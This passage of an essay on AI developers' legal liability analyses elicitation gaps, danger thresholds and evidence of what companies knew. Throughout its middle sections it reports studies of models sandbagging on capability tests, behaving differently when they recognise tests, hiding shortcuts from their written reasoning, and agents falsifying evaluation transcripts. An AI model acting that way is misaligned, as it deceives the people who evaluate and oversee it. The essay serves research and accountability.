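Juries disagreed about what Merck should have done. In August 2005, a Texas jury awarded $253 million to the widow of a man who had taken Vioxx, though an appeals court later overturned the award. In November 2005, a New Jersey jury found for Merck in another case. The judge in that case ordered a new trial after the medical journal that had published VIGOR disclosed the three missing heart attacks, and a second jury found against the company. In 2011, Merck pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx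 for a use the FDA had not yet approved, but no court convicted it of knowingly hiding a danger to the heart.

On the first view, VIGOR alone hardly proves that Merck knew Vioxx was dangerous, because the company had a scientific argument for its own explanation of the result. But Merck knew that one of two plausible explanations was that its drug caused heart attacks, and it concealed that risk from doctors by presenting the other as though it were established. The second view puts more weight on what Merck did next. A careful company whose result fits two explanations looks for a test that could distinguish them. Here that meant a large placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart risk, which Merck never completed.

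AI developers face the same problem when a model does suspiciously well. Twenty-four successes out of 40 might mean that the model has a dangerous ability, or that the answers were in its training data. Repeating the test cannot show which explanation is right, since a model that memorised the answers will do well again. Developers can distinguish the two by testing the model on new tasks, as OpenAI did in its cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra.

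## When tests understate what a model can do: weak elicitation and sandbagging

Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hundreds of hacking tasks, and its developer places it well below the danger line. A few months after release, criminals are using it for the same kind of work, and it succeeds most of the time. Chance is a poor explanation for the low score on so many tasks. The developer may have made too little effort to draw out the model's ability, or it may have arranged the low score. The model may also have held back. Both of the last two are called sandbagging.

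| Cause of the low score | What the developer probably knew | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | That its tests had limits, though perhaps not how much they missed | Ordinary tools, better prompts or more attempts raise the score of the stored model; the logs are full of crashes and refusals |
| Sandbagging by the developer | That the reported score was lower than the model's real one | The tested and released versions differ; settings or training data lower scores only on dangerous tasks; staff messages explain why |
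| Sandbagging by the model | Possibly nothing, unless staff saw warning signs | The model does better on similar tasks that do not look like tests; a little training restores an ability that better prompts did not |

Even an expert who can retest the stored model may find it hard to tell why it underperformed. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a developer can accidentally teach a model to underperform, for example when training meant to remove dangerous knowledge only suppresses it. So finding a suppressed ability does not by itself show that anyone intended to suppress it.

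Proof was easier in the Volkswagen emissions case. Software in the company's diesel cars detected when a car was being officially tested and turned the pollution controls up. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The company could hardly call the clean results an accident, because people had written the software that produced them. A model's behaviour comes from training, so investigators may find no equivalent code.

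An AI developer could also get a low score by giving the model few attempts and basic tools, then say that it was saving money. One way to check that excuse is to look at how the company tested the same model for its advertising. If it gave the model excellent tools and many attempts on the coding benchmarks it advertised, but not on the biology tests, a jury might reasonably suspect that it wanted the biology scores to be low.

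### How much ability weak elicitation can miss

Barnett and Thiergart recount the best-known example, from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in a cybersecurity benchmark. When researchers on Google's Project Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

Newer models tend to need less help, but extra effort can still make a large difference. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Boyi Wei, Peter Henderson and colleagues (2025) estimated what an attacker could do with eight hours on one high-end AI chip, and improved an agent's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting score. Renting such a chip for eight hours costs well under $100, so a developer would struggle to argue that the work was too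 expensive.

More attempts also raise a model's score, but by less than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Bjarnason and colleagues ran a model five times, with an average success rate of 34.4% per attempt. If that had been its chance on every problem, it would have solved about 88% of the problems at least once. It solved 52.9%, because it could solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Evaluators therefore have to run the repeated attempts to measure the gain, since they can't calculate it from the average success rate alone.

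Extra effort to draw out a model's abilities sometimes gives reassuring results. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one further on biology and hacking tasks to see how capable an attacker could make it. Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold in both areas. That result supports a claim of safety much better than a low score without the extra training would have.

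Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can never establish an upper limit on a model's ability, because there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do. On that argument alone, no developer could rule out that its model had crossed a threshold. But they add that when the worry is human misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people could get out of the model. They think evaluators can probably draw out more than amateur attackers can, but might not match a government. It is therefore easier for a developer to defend a finding that novices could not use its model to make a pathogen than a finding that a foreign intelligence agency could not.

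### How much effort a test needs

METR does some basic elicitation and then studies the failures that remain. Some are "spurious", meaning that a little more work would probably fix them, as when a model has the right approach to a task but formats a command wrongly. Others, such as a plan that makes no sense, are harder to fix. METR's *autonomy evals guide*, which advises on estimating a model's ability when an elicitation gap is possible, cautions that evaluators who wrongly treat real failures as spurious will overestimate the model.

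This way of sorting failures would be useful in court. Suppose a model failed 60 of 100 tasks, and the logs show that it crashed its own tools in 35 of those failures. The developer knew, or could have learned in an afternoon, that more than half of the failures were weak evidence of what the model could do. If the other 25 failures were all due to a lack of ability, the model might have been able to solve 75 tasks instead of 40.

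The UK government's AI Security Institute has a similar checklist. Its evaluators look for egregious failures and fix them, make sure the model can use suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that might raise its score. They also record negative results. A 2024 forum post, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, added further training to the usual list of methods and called Meta's elicitation "very poor". Public advice like this makes it harder for a developer to say that nobody knew what good elicitation involved.

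None of this guidance sets a number of hours, and the right number probably differs between models. In 2024, METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 models and could not resolve all their spurious failures. It declined to put an upper limit on their abilities, partly because small changes to the scaffolding still produced substantial gains.

That suggests that a developer should stop only when new elicitation methods no longer raise the score. Imagine two developers who each spend four weeks on elicitation and use a danger line of 50%. The first records weekly scores of 20%, 31%, 39% and 46%, and the second records 20%, 38%, 41% and 41%. The first developer's score was still climbing, so it had good reason to think that a fifth week would take the model over the line, and it should not have reported that the model was below it. The second developer's score had levelled off, which gives it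 a reasonable defence if its staff spent the last two weeks trying new methods rather than repeating old ones.

### When an earlier gap puts a developer on notice

A developer whose tests badly underestimated one model has a weaker excuse if the same thing happens again. Suppose a model scored 20% in the developer's tests, and soon after release outside researchers reached 55% with free tools. The developer then tests its next model the same way and gets 25%. An equal gap of 35 percentage points would put the new model's real score at 60%. The gap may have shrunk, but the developer knows how much its method missed last time, and it needs some reason to believe that the method now works better.

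American courts often admit evidence of earlier, substantially similar accidents to show that a defendant was on notice of a danger. A documented elicitation gap could show the same thing. It would support a negligence claim if the developer did not respond, and perhaps a finding of recklessness if executives had read about the gap and still relied on the old method.

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant in federal court generally cannot use improvements made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent before it. This gives some protection to a developer that might worry that improving its tests would amount to admitting the old ones were bad. However, the rule would not exclude those improvements from a case about a later injury from the next model. If the developer had built a better test after the first injury but not used it on the next model, the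 claimant could tell the jury so.

Gaps that other companies find in their own models are weaker evidence, because a rival's model may respond differently to the same tools. They still matter under the second view, under which a developer must keep up with its field as an expert would. After Project Naptime, no developer of a capable model could reasonably assume that a basic scaffold was enough for a hacking test.

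### Experiments on models that hide abilities

In 2024, researchers showed that models could sandbag when told or trained to. Van der Weij and colleagues got models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their scores on general ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide abilities and found that further training on a few good examples usually restored the abilities. Apollo Research came closer to the case that worries people most when it found that some models did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead their developers to remove the ability.

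Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute, tested whether evaluators could catch a sandbagging model. One team prepared five versions of a Llama model. Two would underperform on certain tests, and three were harmless but behaved in ways that might arouse suspicion. Another team had to work out which were which. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

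In the earlier phase, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three harmless models. After training the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. Guessing would have done slightly better on average. Five models are far too few to estimate an error rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a developer whose staff had looked at the transcripts must have known its model was sandbagging.

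Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score afterward does not prove that a model had been hiding anything. A developer that only wants to know how dangerous its model is can still use the higher score, whatever the explanation.

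This finding may be the most important one for defining what reasonable care requires. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the test itself to remove possible sandbagging. Training on examples of other tasks did not remove it, so a developer that tried only that could not rely on the result. However, the researchers had deliberately created the sandbagging, and an ability may be harder to recover from a model that began hiding it on its own. They also used tests with clear right answers, which an open-ended task such as planning an attack does not have.

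If sandbagging is rare, even a fairly good detector's warnings will often be wrong. Suppose one model in 20 sandbags, and the detector flags 80% of the models that sandbag and 20% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 40 correctly and 190 wrongly. A developer that received such a warning should put the chance of sandbagging at about 17%, which is plenty of reason to do the extra training but too low to count as knowing that the model sandbagged.

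### Models that recognise tests

A model that holds back only during tests must be able to recognise them, and models are getting better at this. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, the laboratory behind the finding, saw the same awareness in Kimi K2.6.

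Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but barely changed that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one task for this comparison, so it is only an early indication.

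*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) describes larger tests at OpenAI that compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the safety tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

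These studies measured how models behaved rather than what they were able to do, and none found a model hiding a dangerous ability. A model that stops cheating when someone is watching might still do its best on a biology test. But once a developer has seen its model's behaviour change with the apparent purpose of a test, it can no longer assume that the model's capability scores are unaffected. The developer should at least check whether the model does better when the same task looks like ordinary work.

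A developer could also try to show that its model cannot deceive it. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can work out facts about its own situation and get around oversight, both of which successful scheming would require. The paper argues that a model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully. This argument is somewhat circular, because a model with both abilities might fail the tests on purpose. It is therefore most convincing for weaker models, and developers will probably be able to rely on it less as models improve. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If other developers do the same, a court could treat such checks as an industry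 custom.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model wrote that it was in a test and should fail on purpose, a claimant would have striking evidence of sandbagging, and any employee who had read the passage would be on notice. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this text for signs of bad intent, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working.

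The absence of such a passage is much weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

A developer can make this problem worse without intending to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model still took them, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

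According to passages from Google's safety report in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common during the run. Anyone relying on the reasoning would probably have concluded that the model was improving when it was getting worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about them. The original run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

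A court that receives a model's reasoning as evidence should therefore ask how the developer trained the model. If training had penalised the model for mentioning cheating or tests, transcripts that mention neither would prove very little. A developer that knew about the penalty could not reasonably cite those transcripts as evidence that its model was not sandbagging.

Models may also leave less reasoning to read. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers say GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

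Models can even tamper with transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that, after the Hugging Face hack, METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. A developer that wants to rely on transcripts later would be wise to store copies where its models cannot reach them.

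### Can a developer be blamed for an ability its model hid?

A developer in this position would say that the model deceived it by holding back on the test, and that nobody at the company knew. Legally, the model's own "knowledge" would generally not count as the company's. A company is legally responsible for what its employees and other agents know, but the Restatement (Third) of Agency takes the position that a computer program cannot be an agent.

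This defence is strong against a claim that the developer actually knew of the ability. It is weaker against a claim of negligence or recklessness, because the developer may have known that its test was unreliable and relied on it without checking further.

The effect of an unreliable test can be large. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 30%. The test gives a low score to 95% of safe models and to only 5% of dangerous models that try their best. If sandbagging were impossible, a low score would reduce the chance of danger to about 2%. Now suppose that a dangerous model has a one-in-five chance of holding back, and that holding back always produces a low score. A dangerous model would then get a low score with probability

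0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24

and the chance that the model is dangerous after a low score would be

(0.30 × 0.24) ÷ (0.30 × 0.24 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 10%

A bigger test of the same kind would hardly help. Even if it never misjudged a model that was trying its best, a low score would still leave about an 8% chance that the model is dangerous. The developer can reduce the risk much further only by making sandbagging less likely to succeed, for example by training the model on correct answers. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how often dangerous models would hold back. But a developer that wrote down "one in five" for that rate and then announced a 2% risk would be contradicting its own estimate.

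Blame should depend on what the developer had seen and what it did next. If staff had noticed the model remarking that it was in a test, and the model's scores were oddly low for its general ability, a careful company would have investigated. Releasing the model without investigating would probably be negligent, and could be reckless if executives knew about the signs and understood what they might mean. If there were no signs, and the company had run the checks that experts recommended at the time, it would have a strong defence under both the first and second views. The victims could then recover only under strict liability.

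Sandbagging is now so widely known that a claimant could call any hidden ability foreseeable. But foreseeability only creates a duty to take reasonable precautions, and a developer can show that it took them. This is harder to show for abilities that people do not have. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators cannot train a model on examples of a new kind of attack if nobody has carried one out. A developer worried about such attacks knows that it cannot use this training, the best available check, and that a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it would be on a familiar task. It would have to justify the release mainly by the strength of its safeguards.

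## Who decides that a danger threshold has been crossed

Even if evaluators find everything a model can do, someone has to decide whether those capabilities count as dangerous, and that is usually the developer. California requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds. Europe's code of practice requires a little more. Companies that sign it must define "measurable" levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, according to METR's survey of safety policies.

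Developers draw the line in four main ways, and each leaves different evidence of what the company believed.

| Basis for the decision | What the record shows about the developer's belief |
|---|---|
| A fixed score | That the model scored above or below a number, but not what anyone thought the number meant |
| Whether the developer can rule the danger out | That the developer thought the danger was possible, but not how likely |
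| Expert judgement | What particular people thought and why, if someone wrote it down |
| An expectation about future models | What the developer predicted, which may differ from what it believed about its current models |

A threshold set as a fixed score is the easiest kind to check later. If a policy sets the line at 50% and executives saw a score of 53%, they cannot deny knowing that the model crossed it, though they can still deny believing that it was dangerous, since whoever chose 50% may have left a wide safety margin. METR found that xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most developers. Microsoft describes its thresholds in words because it wants flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing.

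Thresholds based on fixed scores also stop working as models improve. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks METR used to measure time horizons would take a person 16 hours or longer, so METR does not give precise estimates above that length. A developer with a danger threshold of 24 hours could not have reliably told whether Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in that range, had crossed it.

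### When a developer cannot rule the danger out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which included tighter security for the model's weights and filters to block help with weapons. Its policy required these protections for a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 could do this. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The company thought this was close enough to its threshold that it could no longer rule out the danger. It did rule out the danger for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model it released the same day.

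OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July with ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology, though the company said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Staff at both companies went further in public than the official wording. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company was not claiming to know for sure that Opus 4 was risky, but that its modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to synthesise something like COVID. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the biological risk was "very real" and that releasing ChatGPT Agent without strong safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible.

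A company that announces it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability is taking a precaution, but it is also admitting that it is aware of a risk, though not that the model has the ability. American courts generally allow a claimant to use a company's own statements against it, so the announcement would be strong evidence of the awareness that recklessness requires. The company's defence would then depend mainly on its safeguards.

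How much the company admits by saying "We cannot rule it out" depends on how sure it must be before it would rule the danger out. If it rules a danger out only when it puts the chance below 5%, the statement is true at 6% and also at 90%. To show more, a claimant would need the company's internal estimate, or remarks like Kaplan's and Barak's, which suggest that they took the danger seriously.

The phrase also becomes poor evidence of what a company believed about any one model once the company applies it to every new model. Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 reflected a judgement about that particular model, since the company reached the opposite conclusion about Sonnet 4. OpenAI, by contrast, has treated one model after another in its GPT-5 series as High in biology.

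### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had set "canary thresholds" on three tests: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on flawed web applications, and multi-step attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI considers strong results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High ability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High.

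The evidence was mixed. On the simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 tries, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. On the web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 of these tasks three times each, so the difference was about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be luck. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate test by Irregular, an outside security company.

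According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the model as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which is less guarded than the wording in the system card. A claimant suing OpenAI would quote Altman's statement, and OpenAI would cite the system card in response.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI broke its own safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. The framework calls for special safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The dispute was about whether a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require these safeguards. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with that rating, and said that OpenAI did not appear to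 have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that High cyber ability triggered the safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long stretches without human help. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But the company also said it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy.

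Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

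The weakest part of OpenAI's position is that it treated similar uncertainty in opposite ways. It assumed that the model was over the cybersecurity threshold without proof, but assumed that it was under the autonomy threshold without a definitive test. OpenAI's system card makes the second assumption harder to defend, because it describes the model's performance on the simulated networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The card also reports Apollo Research's finding that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, which is a reason to be careful with any test the model appears to fail.

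In OpenAI's favour, a model can be more autonomous than its predecessors and still fall well short of the level the framework was meant to address. METR later estimated GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon at about six and a half hours, almost the same as GPT-5.2's.

A court would first have to interpret the framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and OpenAI wrote this document alone. OpenAI could answer that a framework is not a contract, and that courts tend to resolve doubts about penalties in the defendant's favour. An honest misreading might not protect the company, because SB 53's penalty for failing to follow a framework does not depend on what the developer knew. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court has publicly ruled on which reading is right.

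### Relying on expert judgement

OpenAI's answer on autonomy relied partly on its experts' judgement. Such judgement can be the best evidence of what a company believed, because it consists of what particular people thought, but a summary can distort it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, such as METR's own tests.

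One answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose eight of ten staff members say a model is below a threshold, one says it is above, and one does not reply. An executive who reads that "nine out of ten" put it below will overestimate the agreement in good faith, and the person who did not reply may have had the most serious doubts. A court would need the original answers to find out what the company knew.

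### Anthropic's expected threshold

A developer can also put a prediction on record. In November 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold for cybersecurity but wrote that it expected capabilities to keep increasing rapidly. After that prediction, it could hardly have claimed to be surprised by GPT-5.3-Codex's abilities three months later.

In its policy, Anthropic has made prediction part of the threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which could make models more dangerous faster than people can prepare for them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" its models' capabilities to improve at twice the baseline pace. The baseline includes the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic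 saw before AI contributed much. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' output. Kwa (2026) estimates from the amount of code Anthropic staff produced that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output by the second quarter of 2026. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026) estimates very roughly, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that researchers would have to work about ten times faster for overall progress to double. Executives could therefore know that their staff were working several times faster without knowing whether the company had crossed the threshold.

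Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, addressed this threshold. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to be informative. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

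METR saw the private version while working inside the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published this on 5 November together with its own, broader assessment, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. The main figures are close to two but very uncertain:

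| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 times |
| METR's overall judgement, October | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The benchmark analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
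| The benchmark analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In a lawsuit, a judge could order Anthropic to show the evidence to the other side's experts in confidence, so the redactions would hinder a claimant less than the public.

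Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its position changed over three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published a system card stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

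On a favourable reading, Anthropic used its rule as intended. Benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for the scores will act late. On a more sceptical reading, relying on expectation let Anthropic avoid conceding that it had already crossed the threshold. Based on METR's report, Cotra thought it had. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence.

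The difference in dates helps explain some of this disagreement. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, whereas METR's estimate of about two was for October. Anthropic may therefore have been right in August and still have crossed the threshold, on observed progress alone, before 10 November.

Its public wording in August is harder to defend. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, an invented but modest figure, the chance that the true factor was above 2 would be about 46%, or somewhat lower if the estimate was probably too high. "Not yet by a factor of 2" matched the company's best guess but gave readers no idea how close the estimate was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

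American securities law has a test that is useful for judging a developer's statement that its model is below a danger threshold. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a company's share registration documents is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The case applies directly to Anthropic's prospectus but not to its risk report. By the same reasoning, though, a developer that publishes "below the threshold" while privately considering a crossing plausible has left out something readers would want to know.

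None of this would prove that Anthropic knew its models were dangerous. The threshold is an early warning, and METR agreed that the risk in July was low. The November determination makes it very difficult for Anthropic to claim later that it did not expect rapid acceleration. But the prospectus does not specify which future models the company had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. The internal forecasts would be much better evidence of what Anthropic believed, but METR could not publish them.

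### Rewriting a threshold after the results arrive

Developers often have good reasons to change a threshold or a test. The original threshold may have been a guess, or the tasks may have become too easy for newer models. But a change can also put a model back below the threshold without making the model safer.

Adding scenarios to a test can move a model from one side of a danger threshold to the other, as OpenAI's simulated networks illustrate. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added four scenarios to the existing 11. The older GPT-5.2-Codex had completed 8 of the 11 (73%) but failed all four new ones, which lowered its score to 8 out of 15 (53%). If the threshold had been 60%, the update would have moved the older model from above it to below it. OpenAI probably had a good reason for the update, since it wanted to test further skills such as evading defences, and GPT-5.3-Codex crossed the threshold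 anyway. But a developer that wanted a lower score could use the same method.

A court could ask whether the developer would have made the change if the result had gone the other way. A developer that finds a fault in its grading software should correct every score, including those that become more alarming. A developer that decides a test was too easy only after a model has passed it may be right, but it should have to explain why nobody raised the problem earlier. Dated documents would help, because a memo criticising the old threshold is much more convincing if it predates the results.

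Anthropic changed its policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The new version no longer required those protections to guard against theft by sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised this as a last-minute weakening. The change concerned safeguards rather than the danger threshold, and Anthropic published it. Anthropic could argue that it had never meant the standard to cover such insiders. Still, the timing raises the suspicion that it relaxed the standard because it could not meet it. Earlier internal documents would be the best way to dispel that suspicion.

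Some revisions make a policy stricter. In its review of the February risk report, METR complained that Anthropic's argument left out the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic then updated its threshold for automated research, and the version in force since July covers that kind of acceleration. Four months later, the company announced that it had met the new threshold. It is hard to call this revision an evasion, although Anthropic still decides for itself what counts as a doubling.

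A series of changes can reveal more than any one of them. If each revision were equally likely to tighten or loosen a policy, five in a row would loosen it only about 3% of the time. A court could therefore reasonably doubt that a company that loosened its policy five times in a row was only correcting mistakes, even if each change came with a sensible explanation.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how honest people can loosen a standard step by step. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. When boosters came back from earlier flights with eroded rings, NASA and its contractor studied the damage and came to treat it as an acceptable risk. On a flight in January 1985, a ring eroded by a third of its radius. A ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said the design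 had a "safety factor of three". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, later objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. A seal failed when *Challenger* launched on an unusually cold morning in January 1986, and seven astronauts died. NASA's officials had known about the erosion but had changed their view of what it meant, partly because nothing terrible had happened yet.

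An AI developer can guard against this by reporting its results under both the old and new thresholds. OpenAI published the outcome of every simulated-network scenario for GPT-5.2-Codex, so anyone can calculate both the 73% and the 53%. If it had published only the 53%, an outsider could not have told how much of the low score came from the new scenarios.

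## What records and public warnings can prove

Dated documents can show whether a developer changed a threshold honestly, and they are also the main evidence in wider disputes about what it knew. Lawyers have to work out what a company believed from records that its staff mostly made for other purposes. A record that clearly describes a danger proves little about what an executive knew if the executive never saw it.

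| Record | What it can prove | Whose knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test logs | What the model did, and so that it had an ability | Nobody's, until other evidence shows who read them |
| System card | What the company was willing to say about the model's abilities and safeguards on that date | The company's, and that of whoever approved the text |
| Committee minutes | Which results and options the members discussed | That of the people present |
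| Staff objection | That someone thought an ability dangerous or a safeguard too weak, and why | The author's, and that of anyone who read it |
| Forecast made before a test | How likely the danger seemed before the score arrived | The forecaster's |
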